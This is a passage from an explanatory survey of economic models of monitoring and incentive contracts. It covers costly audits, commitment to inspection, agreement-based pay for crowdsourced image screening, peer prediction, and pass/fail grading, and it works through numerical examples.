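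The result depends on the principal's freedom to decide when to stop watching. If she had to set the watching time in advance, the final score could take any value, and the best contract would pay a different wage for each. The model could explain why single-bonus contracts are so common. When the principal cannot choose her evidence, such contracts are optimal for a risk-averse agent only if the record has exactly two possible likelihood ratios. Reducing a detailed record to two grades has drawbacks, which a later section covers.

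In this model, the principal can watch for longer and pay a smaller bonus. Suppose that one more unit of effort would lower the agent's utility by 1. With thresholds at −1 and +1, the principal watches for one unit of time on average, and the bonus must be worth 2 in utility. With thresholds at −2 and +2, she watches for four units on average, and the bonus must be worth only 1. In Georgiadis and Szentes's simulations, when the price of information is higher, she buys less of it and pays a larger bonus more often. A higher target for effort raises both the amount of information she buys and the bonus, as in the simple formula above.

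The two-threshold rule holds for agents with constant relative risk aversion if the coefficient γ is above one half. This coefficient measures how much a person dislikes gambles over a given percentage of his pay. It is 0 for a risk-neutral agent, one half for the utility function √w, and 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is below one half, the model has no best contract, because the principal can always get closer to the first-best by paying a larger bonus less often. She does this by setting the lower threshold just below zero and the upper one very high.

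For example, let γ be one third, the minimum wage zero and the cost of monitoring 1 per unit of time. With thresholds at −0.01 and 31.6, the agent gets a bonus of about 545 about once in 3,200 jobs, and monitoring and pay together cost 0.49 per job. With thresholds at −0.0001 and 1,000, the agent gets a bonus of about 544,000 once in ten million jobs, and the total cost is 0.15 per job. This contract resembles Mirrlees's, but uses a rare, huge reward instead of a rare, huge punishment.

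This result relies on the shortcut of checking only small changes in effort, and larger changes are a serious problem here. In the first of these two contracts, an agent who cuts his effort by 0.1 loses only about 0.03 in expected utility from the bonus, because he hardly ever received it, while the effort he saves could be worth nearly 0.1. So he will make the intended effort only if the cost of effort rises extremely steeply just below that level. Georgiadis and Szentes show that the shortcut is safe for their two-threshold contracts when the cost of effort rises steeply enough, but they do not prove this for the rare-bonus contracts.

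### Checking further after a bad sign

A principal who already has a free but imprecise signal, such as sales or a customer complaint, may have to decide when to pay for a closer look. According to Georgiadis and Szentes, Ronald Dye showed in 1986 that, under certain conditions, she should pay for one only if the first signal is bad enough.

The pass–fail record helps to explain why. For the risk-averse agent of the previous section, with c² equal to 10 and a pay floor that never binds, hidden effort adds 5.625 to the principal's cost if she uses the record alone. Now suppose she can also buy an audit, independent of the record, that comes out well with the same probabilities: 0.9 if the agent worked and 0.5 if he shirked. If she audits only after a fail, the added cost falls to 1.61. Since a working agent fails one time in ten, each audit saves about 40. If she audits only after a pass,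 the added cost falls to 4.40, but she audits nine times in ten, so each audit saves only 1.36. A fail is already strong evidence of shirking, and an audit can greatly strengthen that evidence or remove much of the suspicion, whereas an audit after a pass changes much less.

The advice is reversed for a risk-neutral agent who has no savings and no good alternatives. He already gets nothing after a fail, and auditing it would not change that, because even a good audit would not outweigh the fail. If she audits after a pass and pays only when both results are good, expected pay falls from 22.5 to 14.5. She should therefore audit good results when she can only withhold rewards, and bad results when she can still take something away from him.

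Georgiadis and Szentes extend their model to include a free signal. The principal buys more information only if the free signal's score is in a middle range, because very good and very bad scores are conclusive enough to settle the agent's pay. Georgiadis and Szentes note that the resulting pay schedule resembles a typical incentive plan for executives.

### Whether the principal will really check

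All these schemes require the principal to check after the agent has decided whether to work. But if the scheme induces him to work, she already knows that he did, so the check costs her 40 and gives her no new information. An agent who expects her to skip it will shirk. Georgiadis and Szentes assume that she can commit to acquiring the information.

Suppose instead that she can commit only to payments. With a wage of 20 and no fine, a check saves her at most 20, so she never checks and the agent always shirks. With a wage of 10 and a fine of 90 that she keeps, a check brings in 100 if the agent shirked. The outcome is then a mixed strategy on both sides, meaning that each of them acts unpredictably:

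- She checks one job in ten. The agent's expected loss from shirking is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals the cost of effort, so he doesn't mind whether he works.
- He shirks on four jobs in ten. Her expected gain from a check is 0.4 × 100 = 40, which equals its cost, so she doesn't mind whether she checks.

Without commitment, each job costs the employer 10 on average instead of 14, but 40 per cent of the work goes undone. If a finished job is worth more than 10 to her, she would be better off with commitment. A higher wage helps a little, because she can recover more from a worker who shirks. At a wage of 60, he shirks on 27 per cent of jobs.

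If the principal keeps the fines, she has a reason to check, but also a reason to accuse honest agents. Sending the fines to a third party would remove that temptation, but with a wage of 10, a check would then bring her at most 10, and she would stop checking.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies two kinds of principal who delegate work to an AI system. One commits in advance to how often she will inspect each result, and the other commits only to payments and inspects when doing so benefits her. The paper proves that an optimal contract exists for the second kind. It also proves that one exists for both kinds when an inspection can lower pay but never raise it.

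A principal can make her promise to check more believable by signing a fixed contract with an outside auditor or letting a public lottery choose which jobs to check. Checking in full view of many agents also helps, because skipping a check then damages her credibility with all of them. She could also give some tasks to a second worker and compare the answers, which the next section covers. These methods don't ensure that a penalty will follow. Rasmusen notes that punishments written into a contract often fail because both parties would rather renegotiate afterwards.

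### When and whom to inspect

If an inspector can see only the current day's work, an inspection announced in advance gives the agent a reason to work only on that day. One surprise visit each month is better, but once it has happened, he can shirk safely until the next month. Drawing lots every day to decide whether to inspect keeps the chance of a visit constant. With 20 working days a month and an average of one visit a month, that chance is 0.05 a day. If effort costs the agent 10 a day and the only penalty is dismissal, the job has to be worth 200 more to him than his next best option.

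When the principal cannot afford enough inspections for everyone, spreading them evenly may deter no one from shirking. At the wage of 20 in the first illustration, an agent works only if the chance of a check is at least 0.5. If she can afford to check only a quarter of all jobs, everyone shirks under even checking, but announcing that she will check half the jobs of half the staff gets that half to work. Polinsky and Shavell cite the same idea for tax audits, where the authority could concentrate on taxpayers whose surnames begin with certain letters.

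The best frequency of inspection also changes over the course of a job. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) models a principal who pays a fixed wage, can buy any kind of signal about the agent's current effort, and can commit to a plan for monitoring and dismissal. If she needs effort throughout his employment, she does best to look only for rare bad news and dismiss him as soon as it arrives. Under this plan, bad news becomes rarer and more reliable the longer he stays in the job.

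As long as the agent avoids dismissal, his job becomes more valuable to him, which makes dismissal a stronger threat that the principal can use less often. Frequent signals also have a drawback, because the agent learns from each one how secure his job is and can use this to choose when to shirk. The principal in Wong's model therefore combines many weak signals into one strong enough to act on, and otherwise continues as before. Bad news becomes less frequent so quickly that some agents keep the job forever. Wong notes that in real data, the risk of losing a job also declines with tenure.

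If the principal can also reward the agent by letting him stop working, the best plan starts with a trial period. Depending on the case, the agent earns tenure by getting through the trial without bad news or by producing good news before it ends.

*Dynamic Test Design* (2026) considers a principal who does not know whether an agent is good or bad, and who chooses between tests that can produce a pass and tests that can produce a fail. One policy that can be optimal is to run pass-only tests and never stop without a pass. This requires strong commitment, because the longer the principal waits without seeing a pass, the less likely she thinks the agent is to be good, and the more she is tempted to give up.

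### When better monitoring makes things worse

According to the informativeness principle, an additional signal of effort can only help, since the principal can ignore it. Zhu (2019), in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, shows that such a signal can hurt when the principal cannot commit to ignoring it.

Zhu starts with a case in which the principal cannot pay the agent and can only impose a punishment that hurts him without benefiting her. In this illustration, effort costs 10, and one record shows a bad result for 1 per cent of working agents and 20 per cent of shirkers. The punishment has to be 10/0.19 = 52.6, but working agents rarely receive it, so their average loss is 0.53 per job. Another record shows a bad result for 40 per cent of working agents and 80 per cent of shirkers. The punishment is then only 10/0.4 = 25, but 40 per cent of working agents receive it, so their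 average loss is 10. In Zhu's terms, the second record has more incentive power, because a smaller punishment is enough to make the agent work, but less statistical power, because an agent who worked is more likely to be punished.

In the main model, only the principal sees the results of monitoring, and she reports on the agent after each period. When monitoring produces occasional bad news, the best contract induces the agent to work. When Zhu adds a continuous stream of very noisy information about the agent's effort, the agent makes no effort under the best contract. Once a contract is in place, the principal gains by using the noisy stream to punish the agent, since this gets more effort out of him. He foresees this and accepts only a contract that gives her no power to punish him, which also removes his reason to work.

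This result depends on what counts as a credible promise. Zhu acknowledges that better information never hurts in earlier models of private monitoring. Those models use a weaker definition of equilibrium, which allows the principal to stick to ways of reporting that Zhu considers implausible. The case for less monitoring is therefore strongest where evaluation is subjective and the evaluator has wide discretion. A later section covers field trials on whether closer monitoring reduces effort in real workplaces.

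Zhu's remedy is to collect information less often. Measuring overall performance occasionally gives a manager a few fairly reliable results, while tracking the work minute by minute gives many unreliable ones. Recording everything and reviewing it only occasionally does not help, because the manager still has the same noisy information and the same temptation to use it.

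## Checking work by comparing workers' answers

Every scheme so far has relied on a record that depends on effort or an inspection that can expose shirking, but some work offers neither. When a website pays people to say whether photographs break its rules, the answer "acceptable" looks the same whether or not the worker studied the photograph, and the only way to check it is to do the job again. Referees' reports and long-range forecasts raise the same difficulty. The principal can still ask two workers the same question and compare their answers. If both did the work, they should usually agree, so agreement can serve as a signal of effort.

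### Two workers and one photograph

Bohren and Kravitz (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best contract of this kind for a site that hires online workers to screen images. Looking at an image costs a worker 0.02 and always reveals whether it is objectionable. Everyone knows that 95 per cent of images are acceptable. The workers are risk-neutral and don't care whether their answers are right. Each image a worker receives also goes to a second worker with probability q, and he cannot tell which ones do.

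Here q is the share of viewings that have a duplicate, not the share of images that the site sends to two workers. If the site sends half of its images to two workers and the rest to one, every two images produce three viewings, two of which have a duplicate, so q is 2/3. In general, the site pays for 2/(2 − q) viewings per image.

If the site could see whether a worker looked, it would pay him 0.02 per image, which is the first-best. If it can impose fines, it can get as close to this as it likes by making checks very rare and fines very large, as in Becker's account of crime. It pays 0.02 for each image and deducts 0.02/(0.05q) whenever two answers differ. A worker who says "acceptable" without looking is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so his expected loss is 0.02, the cost of the effort he saved. With q at 0.1, the deduction is 4, or 200 times the pay.

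A site can hardly fine online workers, because they can leave the platform. Suppose that payments cannot fall below zero and that the site pays a worker only if a second worker gives the same answer for the same image. If it paid the same amount for every match, a worker who always said "acceptable" would match 95 per cent of the time. Looking at the image would raise his chance of a match by only 5 percentage points, so the site would have to pay an average of 0.40 per image to make looking worthwhile.

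Paying more for agreement on the rare answer works much better. The best contract pays about 0.021/q when both workers say "acceptable" and 0.40/q when both flag the image. (The paper prints the smaller payment as 0.21/q, a misplaced decimal point.) A worker who always says "acceptable" earns 0.95 × 0.021 = 0.02 on average, and one who always flags earns 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. A worker who looks collects in both cases and earns 0.04, or 0.02 after subtracting his effort. Looking is therefore as good as either guess, and a tiny extra payment would make it better.

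Expected pay does not depend on q, as with the rare checks and large rewards of the previous section. The site can therefore make q as small as it likes, and the cost approaches 0.04 per image, half of which is rent.

The contract still works if workers occasionally make mistakes. For example, if each worker misreads one image in a hundred, the payments have to be about 0.026/q and 0.41/q, and the cost rises to about 0.044.

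### Ten images at a time

The site can also hand out ten images as one job and pay only if a second worker saw all ten and gave the same answers. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answer sheets. The site sets the prize for each sheet in inverse proportion to its probability, so that handing in any particular sheet without looking earns about 0.0002 on average. A worker who looks hands in the true sheet, whichever it is, so he earns 1,024 times as much on average, or 0.2002, for effort that costs 0.2. This nearly eliminates the rent and lowers the cost per image to about 0.02. Skipping a single image halves his expected pay, so he would lose 0.1 to save 0.02.

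However, even if a second worker saw every image, a sheet that correctly flagged all ten would have to pay about 2 billion, and less frequent checks would raise the prize further. The most common sheet, with ten acceptable images, would pay 0.0003 for work that cost the worker 0.2. Only a risk-neutral worker facing a site with unlimited funds would accept these terms, so 0.02 is more a theoretical limit than a price a real site could reach.

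### When the site can hide the second answer

These contracts also require workers to trust the site, because a worker gets nothing unless somebody checked him, and only the site knows whether anybody did. Bohren and Kravitz therefore consider a site that cannot forge another worker's answer but can withhold it. A promise is then credible only if the worker gets at least as much when nobody checked him as when somebody checked him and agreed. In practice, the site pays unless it can produce a conflicting answer. A worker who guesses is then paid whenever nobody checks him, so the site must pay more if it checks less often, and it no longer wants q close to zero.

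Bohren and Kravitz put the cost in this case at about 0.10 per image. Their assumptions yield that figure only for ten-image jobs with a single flat payment, where the minimum is 0.0985 with q at about 0.9. Their 2013 version, *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, used these terms and gave the cost as just below 0.10. With larger payments for rare answers, the 2016 formula gives 0.08 per image for single-image jobs and about 0.038 for ten-image jobs. The table lists the lowest cost per image under each set of terms, recomputed from the assumptions above.

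| | One image per job | Ten images per job |
|---|---|---|
| Fines allowed | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| No fines, site reveals all answers, more pay for rare answers | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| No fines, site reveals all answers, flat payment | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| No fines, site can hide answers, more pay for rare answers | 0.08 | 0.038 |
| No fines, site can hide answers, flat payment | 0.80 | 0.099 |

The bottom row is the closest to ordinary practice. According to Bohren and Kravitz, the typical contract on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, pays a flat wage for accepted work and nothing for rejected work. Larger jobs reduce the rent and the duplication. With 100 images per job and a flat payment, the site would send about 27 per cent of images to a second worker, and each image would cost about 0.029. A later section covers pooling tasks more generally.

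### Planted images and specialist checkers

Many sites check workers by mixing in items whose answers they already know. Bohren and Kravitz prove that comparing workers' answers with each other is cheaper. Suppose two workers each receive ten images, including two with known answers. The site learns the answers to 16 new images. If the two workers instead have two images in common, each still faces two checks and needs the same pay, but the site learns 18 answers because the shared images are also new.

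The argument assumes that planted images have the same mix as the rest, but a site can choose which images to plant. A randomly chosen image catches a worker who always says "acceptable" one time in twenty, while an objectionable image planted in every job would catch him every time. Planting is therefore more useful than the theorem implies when shirkers are likely to give the common answer.

The rock band Van Halen used a test of this kind. Its long concert contract required a bowl of M&M's with all the brown ones removed. The singer, David Lee Roth, wrote that if he saw a brown one backstage, he had the whole production checked. The sweets did not affect the show, but anyone who had skimmed the contract was likely to miss the requirement, and Roth could check it at a glance.

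A site could also appoint some workers as full-time checkers, following the economists Alchian and Demsetz's 1972 argument for specialised monitors. In Bohren and Kravitz's model this is wasteful. More frequent checks reduce the pay a worker needs, but each increase in q reduces it by less than the one before, so the site does best to spread checks evenly. For example, with ten-image jobs, a flat payment and a second viewing for half of the images, each image costs 0.104 if all workers face the same q of 2/3. If separate checkers do all the second viewings, first viewers face a q of 1/2 and checkers a q of 1, and each image costs 0.114.

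This result depends on the work taking as much effort to check as to do. Bohren and Kravitz note that a computer program can be far quicker to verify than to write, and a specialist checker may be better for work like that.

### Checking the checker

A supervisor whose diligence nobody can see is in the same position as the image workers. If the scheme makes the staff work, he can report "they worked" every day without looking and always be right. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a contract that makes the monitor responsible for actually monitoring. Azrieli (2021), in *Monitoring experts*, explains that under this contract the principal sometimes secretly tells a worker to shirk and punishes the monitor if he then reports that the worker worked.

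The arithmetic can be the same as for the images. Suppose the monitor needs 2 a day to compensate him for the effort of watching, and the principal secretly orders a lapse on 5 per cent of days. She pays him 40 for reporting a lapse she ordered and about 2.1 for reporting work on the other days. A monitor who reports work every day, or a lapse every day, earns 2 on average. One who watches averages 4, or 2 after subtracting 2 for his effort. If she orders lapses on only 1 per cent of days, the larger payment rises to 200, average pay stays at 4, and she loses less work. By making lapses rarer still, she can get the worker to work as close to every day as she likes, which economists call virtual enforcement.

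The scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor about the secret order. Azrieli describes an alternative in which the principal hires two monitors and pays them only if their reports match. She must still order an occasional lapse, or the monitors would have nothing uncertain to report, but the payments no longer depend on what she ordered. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) found that bounded rewards cannot sustain longer chains of monitors if neighbours can strike corrupt bargains. A later section covers the problems with these chains.

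The same difficulty arises when people pay someone to train a machine-learning model on a remote computer and pay others to verify the training. If nobody cheats, a verifier can approve all the work without checking it. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a "capture-the-flag" protocol designed to keep verifiers checking even when nobody cheats.

### Experts who are sometimes wrong

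In Azrieli's own model, each expert judges which of two states is true. Without effort he is right half the time, and more effort makes him more accurate but not infallible. The principal has to pay before she learns the truth, and payments cannot fall below zero. Azrieli proves that the cheapest contract pays an expert only if all the experts agree, even though one expert's unlucky mistake then leaves everyone unpaid. If experts are risk-averse and there are more than two, the best contract protects each of them somewhat against the others' mistakes but not against his own.

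In his numerical example, the two states are equally likely and an accuracy of 0.5 + e costs an expert 10e². To get 75 per cent accuracy from each of two experts, the principal has to pay each of them 10 when they agree. They agree 62.5 per cent of the time, so each expects to earn 6.25 for effort that costs 0.625. If she could verify the truth, she would need to pay only 5 for each correct answer, or 3.75 per expert on average. She pays the extra 2.50 per expert because she can check each answer only against a colleague's, which may be wrong.

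Asking one expert for more effort can reduce total expected pay, because agreement with a more accurate colleague is better evidence of whether the other expert worked. If the first expert's accuracy stays at 75 per cent and the second's rises from 60 to 70 per cent, the second's expected pay rises from 2.20 to 4.80, but the first's falls from 13.75 to 7.50. The total falls from 15.95 to 12.30.

Identical experts should often get different assignments. Azrieli proves that, ignoring pay, one expert at 87.5 per cent accuracy and another at 62.5 per cent are more useful for any decision than two at 75 per cent, who are more useful than three at 66.7 per cent. In Bohren and Kravitz's model, by contrast, anyone who looks is always right, so a second answer is useful only as a check and equal treatment is best. Azrieli also finds that a few careful experts usually beat many careless ones. If the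 effort cost is e + e²/2 and the states are equally likely, hiring more than six experts is never worthwhile, whatever the decision.

### When honest people expect to disagree

Paying for agreement can penalise honesty when opinions differ. Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or mediocre, and that 90 per cent of diners like a good one and 60 per cent like a mediocre one. A diner who disliked his meal should still think there is a 66 per cent chance that another diner liked the place. If a review site pays the same for every agreement, he will say that he liked it.

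Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solved this with a method known as peer prediction. The system treats each report as a forecast of what another rater will say. Here, "liked it" implies a 0.78 chance that the other diner liked it, and "disliked it" implies 0.66. The system then pays for the accuracy of the forecast using a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which people do best on average by giving their true probability. A common rule pays 1 minus the square of the error, which gives these payments:

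| | Other diner liked it | Other diner disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports liking it | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Rater reports disliking it | 0.88 | 0.56 |

If other raters report honestly, an honest report after a bad meal earns 0.776 on average and a false one earns 0.761. After a good meal, the averages are 0.828 and 0.814. Each rater therefore does best by reporting honestly too.

Because these gaps are small, the scheme is an expensive way to motivate effort. A rater who never visits and always reports liking the restaurant earns only 0.0036 less than one who visits and reports honestly. If a rater needs 1 to make up for the effort of a visit, the site has to multiply the payments by about 280. Even after subtracting the lowest payment from all of them, it would pay about 118 on average. The site could instead pay only when two raters agree, giving 11.1 if both report liking the restaurant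 and 33.3 if both report disliking it. This also makes it worthwhile to visit and report honestly, and it costs 9.3 on average. Azrieli observes that researchers studying peer prediction generally do not ask which contract is cheapest.

Rewarding workers for agreeing with a consensus can discourage them from reporting minority opinions. Azrieli reports that in 2013 a US National Science Foundation programme had grant applicants review one another's proposals. Applicants' own rankings rose or fell with how closely their reviews matched the overall ranking. This gave reviewers a reason to mark down a proposal they admired if they expected others to rate it poorly.

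The scoring method in Prelec (2004), *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks people to predict what others will answer and gives high scores to answers that turn out more common than predicted. An answer can therefore score well without being the majority's. If respondents expect 20 per cent to dislike a restaurant and 25 per cent say that they do, "disliked it" scores well even though three quarters said the opposite. A person who thinks his view is unpopular still does best by stating it. Prelec was concerned with honesty and did not study how to make people exert effort.

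### Agreement without work

In all these schemes, a worker does the job because he expects others to do theirs. The table shows a worker's gain per image, after subtracting effort, under Bohren and Kravitz's single-image contract with more pay for rare answers.

| | Others look | Others always say "acceptable" | Others always flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| He looks | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| He always says "acceptable" | 0.02 | 0.021 | 0 |
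| He always flags | 0.02 | 0 | 0.40 |

If everyone flags every image without looking, each worker gains 0.40 per image, twenty times what honest work brings, and no one gains by changing his answer. The site pays ten times as much as it planned and learns nothing. The extra pay for rare answers, which let the site get honest work cheaply, also makes this outcome attractive. With the prizes of the ten-image contract, the gain from flagging everything would be in the billions.

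Azrieli proves that no payment rule based only on the workers' reports can eliminate equilibria in which nobody's report depends on the truth. In such an equilibrium, finding out the truth doesn't help a worker predict what others will say, so he may as well save the effort. Azrieli thinks the danger is smaller if workers cannot talk to one another and neither answer stands out, because the truth is then the most obvious thing to agree on. This helps little with images, because "acceptable" is the right answer 95 per cent of the time and so stands out.

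The principal can at least make experts earn less by agreeing on an answer without working than by working honestly. In Azrieli's two-expert example, the experts gain 5.625 each if they work, but 10 each if they agree in advance always to say "black". To reverse this, he adds a third message, called "challenge" here. The table shows the payments to expert 1 and expert 2, in that order, with illustrative values for the two small constants in his scheme.

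| | Expert 2: black | Expert 2: white | Expert 2: challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: black | 10.15, 10.15 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0, 0 |
| Expert 1: white | 0.15, 0.15 | 10.15, 10.15 | 0, 10.20 |
| Expert 1: challenge | 10.20, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both experts plan to say "black", expert 1 does better to challenge and collect 10.20. If both plan to say "white", expert 2 does better to challenge, so neither plan is an equilibrium any more. In the best remaining equilibrium for idle experts, they pick black or white at random and earn 5.15 each. Experts who work gain 5.775, and an expert who has worked never gains by challenging. The repair costs the principal 0.15 per expert, and she can make this as small as she likes.

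Planted items go further and can remove the idle equilibrium altogether, because they reward a worker for looking even when nobody else does. Bohren and Kravitz suggest combining them with mutual checking but do not work out the cheapest mixture. In the image example, a worker who starts looking while the others flag everything loses 0.40 per image, so the rewards from planted images would have to be large enough to offset that loss.

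Azrieli credits Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) with showing how to deal with bad equilibria when workers do several tasks. Their method subtracts the agreement that would occur without any work. Suppose that the site pays a worker 0.21 whenever he and a colleague agree on a shared image, and deducts 0.21 whenever his answer to one image agrees with the colleague's answer to a different one. Each answer counts once towards a payment and once towards a deduction. If everyone flags everything, payments and deductions cancel out. If everyone looks at the images, workers always agree on shared images, but answers to different images agree only 90.5 per cent of the time. This leaves an average of 0.095 × 0.21 ≈ 0.02 per image, just enough to cover the effort. A lone guesser among honest workers also averages zero, but he sometimes owes the site money. A site that cannot fine workers therefore has to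 add up the results over many images.

Workers could still agree on a shortcut that takes less effort than examining the images, such as flagging every image with a suspicious file name. Their answers would match and would vary from image to image, so subtracting chance agreement would not detect the shortcut, but planted images would.

### A poor record of the truth

A record that workers cannot influence does not have this weakness, even if it is unreliable. For example, a firm hires a consultant to predict whether a new product will be profitable in the long run. It has to pay him before it finds out, but it will have early sales figures by then. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, studied how well such a record substitutes for the final outcome when the expert is risk-neutral and cannot be paid less than zero.

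If there are only two possible truths, even a slightly informative record can induce any amount of learning feasible for the expert, but a less accurate record makes that learning more expensive for the firm. Suppose that success and failure are equally likely and that finding out which will happen costs the consultant 10. If the firm could wait for the truth, it would pay 20 for a correct prediction and nothing otherwise. If it has to rely on early sales, which point the right way only 70 per cent of the time, it must pay 50 when they support his prediction, or 35 on average.

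Xia compares this record with a second one that points to failure half the time when the product will fail and to success 80 per cent of the time when it will succeed. Neither record is better by Blackwell's ranking, but the first is cheaper whatever the firm wants the expert to learn and whatever his costs are. In this example, average pay is 35 with the first record and about 40 with the second. Xia shows that when there are two possible truths and each record has two possible results, the better record is the one whose results differ more in how strongly they favour one truth over the other.

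When there are three or more possible truths, a noisy record may not be enough. Suppose a middling product produces the same distribution of early sales figures as a product that is equally likely to be a hit or a flop. Any payment rule based on those figures then pays the consultant the same on average in both cases, so he has no reason to find out which one he faces.

Xia also assumes that the expert can learn about the record only by learning about the truth. A consultant who could forecast early sales directly, for example by asking shops about advance orders, would have reason to do that instead of studying the product's long-run prospects.

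## Reducing detailed records to a few grades

The formula for the cheapest contract sets a separate payment for every likelihood ratio, so a detailed record leads to a detailed pay schedule, but few employers write one. A call centre may record every conversation and still rate its staff only "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory", and many jobs pay a base wage plus one fixed bonus. Reducing a detailed record to a few grades before setting pay is called compression. Economists would expect it to raise the principal's costs whenever the discarded detail bears on effort. The increase can be small, but it depends heavily on where she draws the lines between grades.

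### Sorting records into grades

Li and Yang (2018), in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, study a principal who already holds the raw data and pays to process them, as a call centre does when it runs speech-analysis software on its recordings. She sorts every possible record into a limited number of grades and sets a wage for each. Her processing cost depends only on the probabilities of the grades, and it rises whenever she splits a grade in two. It can be measured, for example, by the number of bits needed to store the grade (one bit for two grades, two bits for four) or by entropy, the average number of bits needed when common grades get shorter codes. The agent is risk-averse, chooses between working and shirking, and cannot be paid a negative wage.

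Li and Yang prove that each grade in the best scheme covers a band of likelihood ratios. Suppose a working agent is equally likely to produce two records, one with a likelihood ratio of 0.6 in a low-paid grade and one with a ratio of 0.9 in a better-paid grade. If the principal swaps them, each grade is as common as before, so processing costs the same. But the better-paid grade is now stronger evidence of work, so a smaller bonus is enough. The best scheme therefore contains no such pair. It also contains no two grades with the same wage, since the principal could merge them and save on processing.

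The argument holds however many kinds of data go into the record. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Costly and Flexible Monitoring* (Li and Yang, 2016), an earlier draft, gives the example of an employee with a supervisor's rating and a customer review. The firm could grade him "satisfactory" when the supervisor's rating alone is high enough, or when a weighted score of the two is high enough. Both schemes produce two grades and can cost the same to run, so the firm should choose the one that better separates work from shirking.

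In their worked example, the agent has utility √w, effort costs him c, and a working agent's likelihood ratio is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. With two grades, the best cutoff is 5/6. The agent gets the top grade with probability 1/3 if he works and 2/9 if he shirks, so the bonus B must satisfy (1/3 − 2/9)√B = c. This gives a bonus of 81c² and expected pay of 27c². The same calculation for other numbers of grades gives:

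| Grades | Cutoffs (likelihood ratio) | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 27c² |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.70 | 25c² |
| 4 | 0.93, 0.79, 0.64 | 24.5c² |
| Full record | none | 24c² |

With N grades, expected pay is 24c² + 6c²/(N(N − 1)), so the third grade saves 2c², the fourth saves 0.5c² and the fifth saves 0.2c². If each additional grade cost c² to process, the principal would stop at three. Compression adds comparatively little to expected pay, which is far above the first-best of c² even with the full record, because the evidence is weak and the pay floor leaves the agent a large rent.

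A badly placed cutoff can cost the principal more than having only one cutoff. If the principal pays the bonus whenever the evidence favours work at all (a cutoff of 1), expected pay rises from 27c² to 32c². The best schemes are stricter and put every record with a ratio above 1 in the bottom grade. An agent in that grade already gets nothing, so finer distinctions among bad records would not help the principal.

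When processing becomes cheaper, the principal buys more information and pays less in wages. Li and Yang point to surveys by Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen in which firms with better access to information technology graded their staff more finely. Practices ranged from giving each employee a red, amber, green or blue light to rewarding seniority. The pattern fits the model, but it could also arise because well-run firms both buy more computers and grade people more carefully.

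If the agent has several duties, the principal has to weight the evidence about each duty by how tempted the agent is to neglect it. Li and Yang simulate a cashier who has to scan items quickly and be warm to customers, with only two grades available. As scanner data become more precise, the cashier becomes less tempted to slack on scanning and more tempted to be cold to customers. The principal should then give customer feedback more weight in the grade, even though the quality of the feedback has not changed.

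### Pass or fail with plenty of evidence

Li and Yang hold the evidence fixed, while Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, ask how simple contracts perform as the amount of evidence grows. The agent chooses once among a finite number of effort levels, and his choice then generates n independent signals. For example, a quality-control system may scan one finished part n times, or n students may review a course. The agent is risk-averse, and the floor on pay is low enough for the principal to leave him no rent.

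With enough signals, the best contract costs the principal almost as little as the first-best contract. Frick and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−Kn), where n is the number of signals and K is a constant, and that the gap for the best pass/fail contract shrinks at the same exponential rate. When n is large, the principal gains more from even a slightly larger number of signals than from the freedom to write a more detailed contract.

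The constant K is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. To calculate it, take the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each possible signal and average these logarithms using the probabilities that apply when the agent shirks. For the pass–fail record used throughout, with a 0.9 chance of a pass after working and 0.5 after shirking,

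K = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

Since e^(−0.51) is 0.6, each additional record eventually cuts the gap by about 40 per cent. If the agent has several ways to shirk, K is the smallest of their divergences, because the principal has to deter the one hardest to detect.

This also gives her a simple way to compare types of record when she will have many. Suppose one type of test detects 80 per cent of shirkers and wrongly fails 1 per cent of workers, while another detects 99 per cent of shirkers and wrongly fails 20 per cent of workers. Frick and colleagues calculate a K of about 3.2 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so one test of the first type is worth about two of the second. Kim's ranking, which is based on a single use of each record, does not place either test above the other.

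### Why the pass mark should be lenient

The pass/fail contract matches the best rate only if the pass mark is as low as possible while still making the agent work. Suppose the principal has ten independent pass/fail records, and the agent has utility √w, an effort cost of 1 and a next best option worth 2 in utility. The first-best cost is then 9. An agent who works passes nine records on average, while one who shirks passes five.

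| Passes required for full pay | Working agent falls short | Shirker gets full pay | Utility lost by falling short | Cost above first-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 26% | 1% | 1.4 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 1.3% | 17% | 1.2 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.015% | 62% | 2.7 | 0.001 |

The contract with the lowest pass mark is the cheapest, even though it gives most shirkers full pay, because the extra cost comes entirely from the risk that a working agent bears. Lowering the mark from 7 to 5 roughly doubles the loss the agent must take when he falls short, but a working agent falls short almost ninety times less often. With more records, the second effect grows exponentially, while the first stays limited as long as the mark remains above a typical shirker's score. If the mark goes much lower, shirkers nearly always pass and the loss needed to deter shirking becomes enormous. Requiring only four passes here would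 take a loss of 5.8 in utility, but the agent has only 3 to lose.

Lenient bonuses are common in practice. Frick and colleagues cite a 1998 survey of firms that used bonus pay, in which the most common answer was that 75 to 100 per cent of workers received the bonus. This fits the theory, but managers who dislike delivering bad news would produce the same figures.

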